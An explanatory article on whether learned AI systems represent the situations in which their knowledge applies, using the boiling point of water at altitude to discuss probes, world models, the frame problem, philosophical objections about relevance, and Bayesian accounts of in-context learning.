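# Contextual grounding of machine knowledge: whether learned systems can represent the situations in which their knowledge applies

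## What it means to know when knowledge applies

Contextual grounding of machine knowledge is the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that learns from data to represent the situations in which its knowledge holds, and to answer or act accordingly. Most knowledge holds only under certain conditions, which people rarely state. For example, "water boils at 100 °C" is true at sea level, but at 3,000 metres water boils at about 90 °C, according to a textbook exercise solution from College Physics Answers.

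Air pressure explains the difference. A liquid boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the gas above it, and air pressure is lower on a mountain. New Mexico State University's *High-Altitude Cooking* gives air pressure as 14.7 pounds per square inch at sea level and 10.2 at 10,000 feet (just over 3,000 metres), and notes that stews and vegetables take much longer to cook at high altitude.

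Suppose a cook boiling potatoes in a mountain hut knows that water boils at 100 °C. That fact depends on the condition that air pressure is roughly what it is at sea level. The *situation* is the set of facts about the world, stated or not, that decide whether a piece of knowledge holds or an action works. Here, the hut is at 3,000 metres, where the pressure is about 30% lower. To apply the knowledge to this situation, the cook must notice that the condition fails and boil the potatoes for longer. Many travellers who could recite the altitude rule in an exam would still fail to apply it when cooking in the mountains.

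Research on human expertise treats knowing when knowledge applies as part of what distinguishes experts from novices. *How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter of *How People Learn*, describes expert knowledge as "conditionalized", meaning that it includes the circumstances in which it applies. But nobody's knowledge includes all of them. Chang (2007), in *The Myth of the Boiling Point*, argues that even pure water at normal pressure doesn't always boil at 100 °C, and that the temperature can vary by several degrees. A complete list of conditions may not exist even for a fact this simple. Early AI researchers encountered a related difficulty, the frame problem, when they tried to write such lists down.

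Now take three small computer programs that report the boiling point of water. The reciter prints "100 °C" whatever anyone types in. The altitude table looks up the altitude in a fixed list. The pressure calculator works out the air pressure, or reads it off a barometer, and computes the temperature from that. Snyder, in *Calibrating Thermometers in Boiling Water*, supplies the two formulas it would need, where *h* is altitude in feet, *P* is pressure in inches of mercury and *T* is the boiling point in degrees Fahrenheit:

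*P* = 29.921 × (1 − 0.0000068753 × *h*)^5.2559

*T* = 49.161 × ln *P* + 44.932

At 3,000 metres (9,843 feet), the pressure is 20.7 inches of mercury and the boiling point is 193.9 °F (90 °C). Weather also affects the boiling point. If the barometer at sea level drops to 29.0 inches, the boiling point falls by 1.53 °F, or a little under 1 °C, according to Snyder's table.

| | Sea level, ordinary day | 3,000 metres | Sea level, barometer at 29.0 inches |
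|---|---|---|---|
| Reciter | 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |
| Altitude table | 100 °C | 90 °C | 100 °C |
| Pressure calculator | 100 °C | 90 °C | 99 °C |

At sea level on an ordinary day, nobody could tell the three apart by their answers. A test on a mountain would identify the reciter, but a tester who stopped there might conclude that the altitude table takes account of air pressure. The table contains nothing about pressure, and only a test in bad weather would show this.

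The reciter has *pattern competence*, meaning that its output is correct because of regularities in the cases its maker had in mind, and may not be correct when the situation changes. The altitude table relies on a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in familiar cases but not in general. More generally, *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) points out that a look-up table can reproduce any finite set of inputs and outputs that a more thoughtful process could produce. The two differ on inputs outside the table, as when a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12.

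### How learned systems work

One can settle the matter for a hand-written program by reading its code. Modern AI systems have no such code, because nobody writes their rules by hand. Most are *neural networks*, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Training* is the search for good weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an algorithm that adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so that its performance improves. A network's *stored knowledge* is whatever training has encoded in its weights.

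A *language model* is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) briefly describes how one works. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes an internal state, essentially a long list of numbers, for every token's position. Through *attention*, the state at one position can draw on the states at earlier positions. If a question begins with "in a hut at 3,000 metres", those words can affect what the model computes when it reaches "boil". The model produces its answer from the final layer's state at the last position, so information about the altitude affects the answer only if it reaches that state.

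Developers usually train a language model in stages, each of which changes the model's weights. *Pre-training* on a huge and varied body of text produces a base model, which predicts text. *Fine-tuning* then trains the base model on a narrower set of text, such as exemplary dialogues, to turn it into a useful assistant.

The *input context*, by contrast, is the text, images or sensor history that a model receives when it answers or acts. It does not change the weights, but it can change behaviour considerably. A language model given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task will often continue in the same manner, an ability that researchers call *in-context learning*. An answer about the hut can therefore draw on both the "100 °C" in the weights and the "3,000 metres" in the input, and the two may conflict.

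Problems tend to arise when the conditions of use differ from those of training, a difference known as *distribution shift*. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes some well-known cases that predate large language models. The makers of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant noticed that it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. In their data, photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. Another system played the video game Breakout very well, but its performance collapsed when researchers moved the paddle up or down by a few pixels.

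*The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, a column in Communications of the ACM, adds the example of road-sign recognisers that mistake bird-stained stop signs for speed limit signs, and concludes that machines cannot read context at all. That conclusion seems too strong for such examples to support. A sign recogniser receives only a picture, while a language model can take in a whole paragraph about the hut, the weather and the stove, though whether it uses that paragraph well has to be tested.

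Describing systems that act requires a few more terms. In the standard description, an *agent* is in some *state* of its environment and chooses an *action*, which leads to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that it uses to choose actions. For a kitchen robot, the state includes the air pressure and the water temperature, the actions include turning up the burner, and the policy determines which action the robot takes in a given state. The robot rarely knows the full state. It gets observations, such as a camera image and perhaps a thermometer reading, and has to infer the rest, including the altitude if it can.

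### Two senses of "world model"

People often debate whether AI systems grasp their situation by arguing over whether the systems have a "world model". Mitchell notes that the phrase has no agreed definition, and a fair amount of the disagreement comes from people using it in two different ways.

The term "world model" sometimes means a *state model*, an internal representation of how things currently stand. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the term this way in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network holds a simplified floor plan of the living room and the robot's position on it. They deliberately leave the ability to simulate what an action would do out of their definition.

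In the other use, a world model is a *dynamics model*, a predictor of the next state from the current state and an action. In its simplest form:

*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is the current state, *a* the action, *s*′ the state that follows, and *f* the function that the system has to learn. *WoW* (2025), a paper on learning through physical interaction, defines a world model this way, with an extra term for the agent's overall plan.

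In the hut, a state model would record that the pressure is 20.7 inches, the water is at 85 °C and the burner is on. A dynamics model would predict what the thermometer will show in two minutes if the cook turns the burner up. The reading should climb to 90 °C and stay there. Mitchell, borrowing from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, makes a similar comparison with models of the solar system. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where the planets will be relative to one another later. Only a simulator that includes gravity can help predict what would happen if the Sun were 5% heavier.

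A system can have a good model of either kind without a good model of the other. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) observes that a system may work out a compact state that is good enough for decisions and still render poor pictures of the future. A video generator may lose track of whatever is out of sight, even if the futures it produces are strikingly realistic. The paper argues that system design should put understanding the present first, with prediction supporting it, though other researchers put prediction at the centre. The paper's view fits the boiling water example, at least, because a prediction that starts from the wrong air pressure will be wrong however good *f* is.

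### Three questions

"Does the machine understand that water boils at a lower temperature up here?" is hard to answer, partly because people mean such different things by "understand". It breaks down into three narrower questions that researchers can investigate separately:

1. Does the system encode the situation?
2. Does it use what it encodes?
3. Is the encoding tied to the actual world?

Researchers often study what a network encodes by using a *probe*, a simple function trained to read some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. For the boiling point, they might record a model's internal states as it processes many passages set at known altitudes, then check whether a probe can recover the air pressure for passages it wasn't trained on. If it can, the internal states contain that information, but the network may have contributed little to it. Li and colleagues point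 out that simple counts of which words occur near which others contain a rough picture of some social and geographical facts, so a probe may just pick up structure that was already in the data.

Information that is readable from a network's activity may also play no part in its response, which makes it an *inert representation*. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports on language models that had to count letters in words. Probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers, and the count was reliably present whether or not the model answered correctly.

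*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use a layout they had inferred from context. The researchers assigned unrelated words to squares on a grid, which they didn't show to the models. They then gave several openly available models a long sequence of words in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. The models' internal states came to mirror the grid. But when the models were also given examples of a simple rule, such as "go two squares down", and asked for the next case, they got only about 40% right on a grid of 16 words. Some models passed 75% when given the coordinates explicitly instead, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The internal states had also partly lost the layout by the time the examples appeared, which suggests that some of the failure came from not retaining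 it. The strongest commercial models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, did better but were still unreliable.

The direct way to test whether a network uses a representation is to change it and see whether the output changes. Li and colleagues recount a study of a network trained on Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the text was positive or negative. By fixing that unit's value, the researchers could make the network produce positive or negative continuations. In the kettle example, the equivalent test would be to alter the encoded air pressure and see whether the answer moves from 100 °C towards 90 °C.

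A system could pass both of these tests and still be wrong about the kitchen it is in. If the pressure calculator's barometer has jammed at 29.921 inches, the program encodes a pressure, uses it correctly, and reports that water boils at 100 °C on top of a mountain. The failure is in its *grounding*, the connection between a system's internal representations and the things they are about. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a human example, in which a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual system carries exactly as much statistical information about the scene as anyone else's, so a measure of information alone can't detect the mistake. For a model that has only processed text, a further worry is whether its representations connect to anything outside the text at all. Philosophers call this the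 symbol grounding problem.

A correct answer does not show that a system represents the situation in which its knowledge applies. A system that only recites "water boils at 100 °C" is right at sea level without representing the situation at all. "About 90 °C at 3,000 metres" is also weak evidence, because it is the published answer to a textbook exercise that a language model may well have memorised. A model that gets the altitude only from a user's message can give the right figure for that altitude even when the user's kettle is somewhere else. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, credit language models with "instrumental knowledge", which they define by the tasks a model can do, and treat how far that knowledge draws on a model of the world as a separate question.

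Wrong answers are also ambiguous, because a model may have the relevant information but not use it. Laubrock tested language models on whether statements were true, including statements containing "not". Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Further training after the base stage corrected this.

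Varied tests can provide evidence that a system has not simply stored every case, even if no one looks inside it. Each new combination of altitude, weather and cookware would require a bigger look-up table, and at some point it stops being plausible that the system relies on one. But tests alone may not settle the matter. The altitude table passed the obvious test and failed one that a tester would think of only after realising that pressure was what mattered. Li and colleagues argue that the dispute is often about whether good performance has any chance of carrying over to cases that the test left out.

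## Describing situations in logic, and the objection about relevance

For several decades from the late 1950s, the main plan for giving machines common sense was to write knowledge in formal logic. A program would store sentences about the world and deduce from them what to do. People now call this approach classical or symbolic AI. Its best-known tool for describing change is the *situation calculus*, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out in 1969. They defined a situation as the complete state of the world at one instant, which includes far more than the few facts that determine whether water boils at 100 °C. They didn't expect anyone to describe a situation completely, so a program would reason from some facts about it.

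In the notation that later became common, a property that can change takes the situation as an argument, so Colour(A, Red, *s*) means that object A is red in situation *s*. The situation that results from doing action *a* in *s* is written do(*a*, *s*). A set of formulae about do(*a*, *s*) is therefore a dynamics model written by hand.

### The frame problem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains the main difficulty with two actions, painting and moving. Painting an object gives it a colour, and moving it gives it a position:

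Colour(*x*, *c*, do(Paint(*x*, *c*), *s*))

Position(*x*, *p*, do(Move(*x*, *p*), *s*))

Suppose object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue, then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden. But only its position follows from the formulae, because they don't rule out that moving A changed its colour.

A programmer can close the gap with *frame axioms*, formulae stating that an action leaves a property alone:

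Colour(*x*, *c*, *s*) → Colour(*x*, *c*, do(Move(*x*, *p*), *s*))

Position(*x*, *p*, *s*) → Position(*x*, *p*, do(Paint(*x*, *c*), *s*))

Two extra formulae are manageable, but the number grows quickly. Most actions leave most properties unchanged, so *M* actions and *N* properties require almost *M* × *N* frame axioms. With 20 actions and 50 properties, there are 1,000 action–property pairs. If each action changes two properties, 40 pairs need a formula for the effect and the other 960 need a frame axiom. Each additional action of this kind requires another 48 frame axioms. The *frame problem*, in its original technical sense, is how to represent these non-effects without writing a separate formula for each.

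Programmers would like to replace the 960 axioms with a single default rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless something indicates otherwise. Classical logic can't express this rule because it is *monotonic*, meaning that new premises never remove an old conclusion. A program using the default might conclude that moving an object left its color unchanged, then have to withdraw that conclusion on learning that the object landed in a pot of paint. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, which allow conclusions to be withdrawn. In McCarthy's version, circumscription, a property persists through an action unless the case is "abnormal", and the program assumes as few abnormal cases as the known facts allow.

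In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found that this method fails on a simple story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then fires it at Fred, who is alive at the start. Firing a loaded gun at Fred kills him. The sensible conclusion is that the gun stays loaded during the wait and Fred dies. After the loading, this version of the story contains one abnormal case, because Fred doesn't stay alive through the shot. In another version, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no stated reason, and Fred survives. That version also contains just one abnormal case, so counting abnormalities gives no reason to prefer either. The program can conclude only that Fred is dead or the gun unloaded itself.

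Raymond Reiter's solution, published in 1991, goes through the properties instead of the actions. For each property *F*, the programmer writes one *successor-state axiom*:

*F*(*x*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ γ⁺(*x*, *a*, *s*) ∨ [*F*(*x*, *s*) ∧ ¬γ⁻(*x*, *a*, *s*)]

Here γ⁺ covers every way in which action *a* could make *F* true, and γ⁻ every way in which it could make *F* false. In words, *F* holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held already and the action didn't make it false. For colour, the axiom becomes:

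Colour(*x*, *c*, do(*a*, *s*)) ↔ *a* = Paint(*x*, *c*) ∨ [Colour(*x*, *c*, *s*) ∧ ¬∃*d* (*a* = Paint(*x*, *d*) ∧ *d* ≠ *c*)]

Moving A to the garden doesn't involve painting it, so if A was blue before, it stays blue. Likewise, waiting isn't on the list of actions that unload the gun, so the gun stays loaded. Fifty of these axioms, one for each property, replace the 40 effect formulae and the 960 frame axioms.

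The saving depends on the assumption that the programmer has listed every way each property can change. Under the colour axiom above, for example, an object moved into a pot of paint keeps its old colour. Indirect effects make such lists harder to complete, a difficulty called the *ramification problem*. If a robot takes a cup containing a spoon from a cupboard, the spoon moves too, so the axiom for the spoon's position has to include moving the cup, and also moving the tray the cup stands on. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, at least well enough for people who work in logic-based AI.

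The *qualification problem* is closer to the boiling potatoes, since it concerns the conditions under which an action works at all. McCarthy's example was using a rowboat to cross a river. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. The boat can't have a leak or be chained to the bank, and anyone can add more conditions. Circumscription helps because it lets a program assume that nothing prevents the crossing unless its facts imply that something does. If someone then adds the fact that the oars are missing, the program withdraws its conclusion, but only if someone has also specified that rowing requires oars. An obstacle that no one has connected with boats doesn't affect the conclusion, even if it is explicitly recorded in the program's database.

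### Making context an object

If nobody can list all the conditions for each fact, an alternative is to sort facts by the kind of situation they belong to. In 1974, Marvin Minsky proposed that a program should store knowledge in packages he called frames (unrelated to the frame problem). The frame for a child's birthday party has slots for the cake, the presents and the games, each with a default value. A program that reads that Jane is going to such a party can infer that she will probably bring a present, although the text doesn't mention one.

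This is an easy way to supply unstated facts, but it works only if the program has picked the right frame. A kitchen in a mountain hut has a stove, a pot and a sink, so it fits the ordinary kitchen frame unless someone included a slot for air pressure. Minsky proposed that the program should switch to a related frame when the current one fits badly, but in the hut nothing would indicate a bad fit until the potatoes came out hard. In 1979, Hayes also argued that frames, apart from their defaults, were mostly ordinary logic in a new notation.

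McCarthy, for his part, wanted to reason about contexts within logic. He wrote ist(*c*, *p*) to mean that proposition *p* is true in context *c*. "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, which doesn't commit the program to there having been such a person. A program can "enter" a context, reason there as if nothing else existed, and then leave with its conclusion marked as belonging to that context. Moving a fact from one context to another takes a *lifting rule*. For a kitchen *k*, one might write:

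ist(SeaLevelCookbook, *p*) ∧ Altitude(*k*) < 300 m → ist(*k*, *p*)

By this rule, "water boils at 100 °C" carries over to a kitchen in Amsterdam but not to the hut. Lifting rules can also adjust a fact when transferring it between contexts. McCarthy and Saša Buvač considered organisations whose databases list different prices for the same aircraft engine because some prices include spare parts. A rule that accounts for the parts lets a program use one organisation's figure in another's context.

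The notation lets a person write down a condition once they have thought of it. The rule about kitchens has its own unstated conditions, since it ignores the weather and pressure cookers. A wider context could state those, but McCarthy accepted that there is no outermost context in which every condition is explicit.

Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, tried this on a large scale. Its staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, eventually millions of assertions, and found that they couldn't keep them all consistent. They divided the collection into *microtheories*, groups of assertions that share background assumptions. A microtheory inherits assertions from more general ones and should be internally consistent, but two microtheories may contradict each other. Cyc could thus include both the assertion that vampires don't exist and the assertion that Count Dracula is a vampire, in separate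 microtheories. The division also speeds up reasoning, because the program doesn't have to search most of its knowledge to answer a given question. But each query has to specify a microtheory, so the user or the application's programmer often had to work out the context first.

### The objection about relevance

In 1984 Daniel Dennett illustrated the difficulty with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. R1 has in memory that the bomb is on the wagon too, but hasn't worked out that its plan will bring the bomb along. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the consequences of its actions before acting. The bomb goes off just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The designers teach their next robot, R2D1, to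 tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones. The bomb goes off while R2D1 is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore.

Reiter's axioms don't help R2D1. They would let it represent the consequences of pulling the wagon very compactly, but its trouble is knowing which of them to think about. Philosophers took up this wider frame problem in the 1980s, above all Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

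1. A machine with a great deal of knowledge can't go through all of it every time it acts.
2. It therefore has to consider only what is relevant.
3. What is relevant depends on the context.
4. No fact is irrelevant in every context, so nobody can rule any out in advance.
5. To recognise the context, the machine has to pick out the relevant features of its surroundings, and which features those are depends on a wider context.
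6. So a machine that works by rules needs rules for applying its rules, and so on without end.

The third step is easy to accept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard. The fact that it can now fill the cup is relevant if its job is to make tea, but the patch of shelf where the cup stood is what matters if its job is to clean the cupboard.

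The fourth step comes from Fodor, who compared everyday thinking to science, where a finding in one field may turn out to bear on a theory in any other. His puzzle is how a mind works out, without being told, that bananas and mandolins are the things to look up. Search engines don't solve this puzzle. They can find every page that mentions both in a fraction of a second, but only after somebody types in the two words.

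Fodor also questioned the default assumption that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. The default works only with a sensible list of properties, and Fodor asked what makes a list sensible.

Steps five and six come from Dreyfus, who wrote that the AI worker "is faced with a regress of contexts". They are the most damaging steps for Minsky and McCarthy, because the regress concerns tasks like choosing a frame or a lifting rule.

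One reply is that people don't always judge relevance correctly either. McDermott pointed out that people often miss consequences of their actions that they had all the information to foresee, as novice chess players do. On this view a machine needs only *bounded rationality*, meaning rules of thumb that usually work in the time available. Fodor answered that someone still has to say where the machine should stop looking, so the original question remains open. His answer is fair if a programmer has to specify that stopping point, but it has less force if something else can set it, as evolution presumably did for people.

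Another reply was to do without the stored description. Rodney Brooks's robots reacted fairly directly to their sensors, so they had no database of beliefs to revise after each action. The philosopher Michael Wheeler considers this the right direction. Dreyfus agreed only in part, arguing that the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" because they responded to fixed features of their surroundings and couldn't register a change in what those features meant.

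Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger, who held that people are first of all engaged in practical activities and only occasionally step back to contemplate facts. A cook at work doesn't start with neutral facts and then look for the relevant ones. Physics World's *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together* reports Dreyfus's claim that an AI built on this view would show why the frame problem never comes up. He preferred Walter Freeman's model of the brain, in which past experience shapes a set of stable patterns of activity and a new stimulus moves the brain into one of them. But people do sometimes step back to work out what matters in an unfamiliar situation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Dreyfus doesn't explain how.

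### Networks that learn what is relevant

Modern networks contain no rules of relevance for anyone to write. In a language model, much of the selection takes place through attention. For each position in the text, the network computes three lists of numbers from its internal states, which engineers call a query, a key and a value. To decide how much position *i* should draw on position *j*, it multiplies the query of *i* by the key of *j*, scales the result to get a score *s*ᵢⱼ, and converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

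αᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ᵢₖ)

Suppose the text mentions 3,000 metres, a red kettle and a Tuesday, and the model has to give the boiling point. If the three score 3, 0 and 0 at that point, the altitude gets 91% of the weight and the other two get about 4.5% each. If the question is about the kettle's colour, the query is different and the kettle can get most of the weight. So what the network selects can vary with the task, as Fodor and Dreyfus required.

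The regress does not start here, because the network computes the scores by arithmetic on internal states and learned weights and needs no further rule for choosing which rule to apply. It also does not have to guess in advance which parts of the input to examine. In the standard design, each of the many attention units working in parallel computes a score between each position and itself and every earlier position, which comes to about 50 million scores per unit for a text of 10,000 tokens. R1D1's exhaustive approach is practical if each item takes only a multiplication.

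Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, a Heideggerian reading of machine learning, grants that attention can pick out relevant features without an endless series of rules, and that Dreyfus was partly wrong about what engineers could achieve, but denies that this answers Dreyfus's deeper criticism. He argues that attention turns relevance into a calculated closeness between lists of numbers, whereas things are relevant to a person because the person cares how they turn out. He adds that a network can assign 60% to one reading of a situation and 40% to another, but can't recognise that some situations call for commitment instead of a probability. *Haugeland's understanding*, an article on the philosopher John Haugeland, likewise treats caring and taking responsibility, or "giving a damn", as preconditions for understanding.

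These may be good reasons not to say that machines "understand", but they have little bearing on whether a model will take the altitude into account, which is a matter of engineering under Shakeri's concession.

Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT still can't do (but we might do with it)*, find a gap in Dreyfus's argument. On their reconstruction, Dreyfus described chess as uncomputable in practice because he saw only a few ways for a machine to play it. The machine could work through every line of play, but that would take far too long. It could use a mathematical shortcut like the one for the matchstick game nim, but chess has none. Or it could prune the possibilities with rules of thumb, but experts can't put what they know into such rules.

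But Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, also used a store of 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position had come up before, it could favour the moves with which strong players had won. This let it draw on their skill without anyone having put that skill into words. Martin and Williams see ChatGPT as a descendant of this technique, with a vast body of human writing in place of the games.

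Their argument answers Dreyfus's claim that machines cannot acquire unstated know-how, but it gives less reason for confidence about unusual situations. In chess, the board contains everything relevant, and the records show all of it. But people writing about potatoes seldom mention air pressure, because it seldom matters to them.

Rothschild's *The New Associationism* (2026) makes a broader case for learning from data. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn complained in 1988 that neural networks treat learning as "a sort of statistical modeling", which they thought too weak to acquire the systematic rules behind much of human thought. Rothschild replies that gradual correction of errors has since produced systems that use language and play games at a superhuman level, although their designs also go well beyond what early advocates of such learning had in mind. If he is right, we shouldn't be too confident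 in armchair arguments about what statistical methods can't learn.

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) presents the most ambitious recent argument on the other side, that no algorithm can fully capture how living things pick out what matters. Organisms live in a "large world", where the features that might be relevant form no definite set and share no property, while an algorithm operates in a "small world" defined by its makers. To search for the relevant features, an algorithm needs a well-defined space to search, but finding that space takes another search, and so on. Organisms escape this regress, they argue, because they have to keep themselves alive, which gives them goals of their own and makes some things good or bad for them. Jaeger and colleagues extend the claim to machine learning without labelled examples, where they say people still supply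 the frame, if only implicitly.

The weakest step in the objection is the inference that no algorithm can pick out what is relevant because nobody can write down a complete theory of relevance. A trained network doesn't contain such a theory, and nobody had to list the relevant features before training it. People did choose its data and training objective, which may well limit what it can pick up. But evolution limits organisms too, and experiments seem to be needed to find out how tight either limit is.

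The point about goals is better, though it shows less than Jaeger and colleagues want. A kitchen assistant has to work out what is relevant to the cook, who has goals, even if nothing is relevant to a machine that has none. Jaeger and colleagues also accept that algorithms can superficially mimic the process. If the mimicry got the potatoes cooked in every hut, the cook would have little reason to object. Presumably the researchers expect the mimicry to fail in situations nobody anticipated, an expectation that can be tested.

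Other researchers use the same theory of relevance as a guide to building systems. *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns it into principles for helping AI systems organise very long inputs. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes values as filters that determine which aspects of the world deserve attention. In its example of chess, 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns make about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, far too many to examine. A player instead judges whether a move leads in the right direction, without following it to the end of the game. Programs that learn to judge positions do the same, and they now play better than any human.

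So the regress looks like a sound objection to a program that has to find its context by applying explicit rules, but a poor one to networks in general. Some philosophers have argued that the frame problem arises for networks too, and a version of Fodor's worry does still apply to them. Training teaches a network what tended to matter in its data, but if anything can be relevant, something that rarely mattered in training will eventually matter. Networks can also learn to attend to the wrong things, as the skin-lesion classifier did with rulers. Language models can make the opposite mistake and overlook something essential, as when one advises a person to walk to a nearby car wash and leave the car at home.

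In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) write that the more careful sceptics think language models perform well on cases similar to their training examples but unreliably elsewhere. Good answers can come from memory or shortcuts, so Millière and Buckner recommend using new test items and carefully controlled conditions.

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure directly how well models handle the frame problem. The model plays a city guide and is given ten facts, including a broken-down car, an ice cream giveaway, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment and a park full of mimosa in bloom. A user wants to go to the library. The model has to say which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then revise its plan when it learns that a path is closed and the user asks to go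 on to a museum by train. Thirteen models and model versions answered five times each, and ChatGPT-4o marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0, while several small models scored close to zero. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacity to give meaningful and stable responses to the frame and symbol grounding problems.

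The scores are weak evidence for that. Fodor's puzzle was how a mind finds the few facts that matter among everything it knows, but the prompt supplies only ten sentences and a reminder that some of them are irrelevant. It also doesn't say where the library or most of the other things are, so a marker has no correct route to compare an answer with and can reward only what sounds sensible.

The model that marked the answers was also one of those being tested, and Oka acknowledges that nobody checked its marks against human judgement. One reason to doubt the marks is that a small model called Phi 3 scored 28 and a compressed version of it scored 19, although Oka describes the content of their answers as superficially identical. That gap is wider than the one between ChatGPT-4o and Claude.

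Five answers to a single prompt also can't show whether a model's judgement of relevance depends on the situation. Almost anyone would guess that a collapsing building matters to a pedestrian and flowers don't. A more informative test would keep the ten facts but change the request, so that the user wants to photograph something in bloom on the way to the library. The mimosa would then be one of the most important facts, and a model with only a stock idea of what matters to pedestrians would still ignore it.

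## How a language model infers the situation from its input

Stories often leave their setting unstated. A passage may mention crampons drying by a stove without saying that the scene is a mountain hut, and a language model can predict the next words more accurately if it infers the setting. Xie, Liang and colleagues argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that this ability to infer what is unstated also explains in-context learning.

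Their illustration is a prompt made up of "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was". The language model GPT-3 favoured "Polish" as the next word, although nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples. Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document has a hidden *concept*, such as being a short biography, that shapes all its sentences. Inferring the concept from the early sentences helps to predict the later ones, so training rewards that inference. A prompt full of examples then triggers it too:

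*p*(output | prompt) = ∫ *p*(output | concept, prompt) *p*(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its *prior* (how common it was to begin with) multiplied by how probable the prompt would be if that concept were the right one.

Suppose there are only two settings. Five per cent of stories take place in high mountains and 95% near sea level, and the word "crampons" has a probability of 0.1 in a mountain story and 0.001 in a sea-level one. Then:

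*p*(mountain | "crampons") = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.95) = 0.005 / 0.00595 ≈ 0.84

A single word has raised the probability of a mountain setting from 5% to 84%. A second, independent cue that is ten times more likely in the mountains than elsewhere would raise it to 98%.

A model could still identify the setting perfectly and get the boiling point wrong, because the other factor in the formula, *p*(output | concept, prompt), reflects what people write in texts of that kind. If most mountain stories that mention a boiling point give it as 100 °C, the model could do the same.

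Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial documents generated by hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states and emit words. They assumed that the language model predicts these documents perfectly and that the prompt's concept is among those in the training data. Under these conditions, each example multiplies the advantage of the right concept over its rivals. If an example is typically five times as likely under the right concept, four examples favour it by 625 to 1. But prompts also contain noise, because they join examples in ways that ordinary documents don't. Biographies, for instance, don't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof shows that if each example provides more evidence than noise, the predictions approach the best possible accuracy as examples accumulate.

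Small networks trained on artificial documents learned from examples, and did better with more and longer ones. When the training data lacked the hidden concepts, the ability didn't emerge properly. But a hidden Markov model doesn't generate real text, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) stresses that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### Do models follow Bayes' rule?

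Some later experiments support the account. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave models sequences of biased coin flips. The models often started with skewed expectations but updated them broadly as Bayes' rule requires. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bayesian formula to the behaviour of small open models. For data left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the main model's actual probabilities. *Stories in Space* (2026) extends the approach to ordinary stories, whose events and themes develop as the text goes on.

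Other researchers object that real Bayesian inference must meet stricter conditions. One is the *martingale property*, which requires the current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts one expects to make after seeing more data. Suppose a model is given a sequence of coin flips and predicts a 60% chance of heads on the next flip. If someone extends the sequence with flips drawn from the model's own predictions, its forecast may rise or fall in any one run, but it should still average 60% across many runs. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence that language models violate this property, and that their in-context learning is therefore not Bayesian. Models also weight examples differently depending on their position, although the order of independent examples shouldn't matter.

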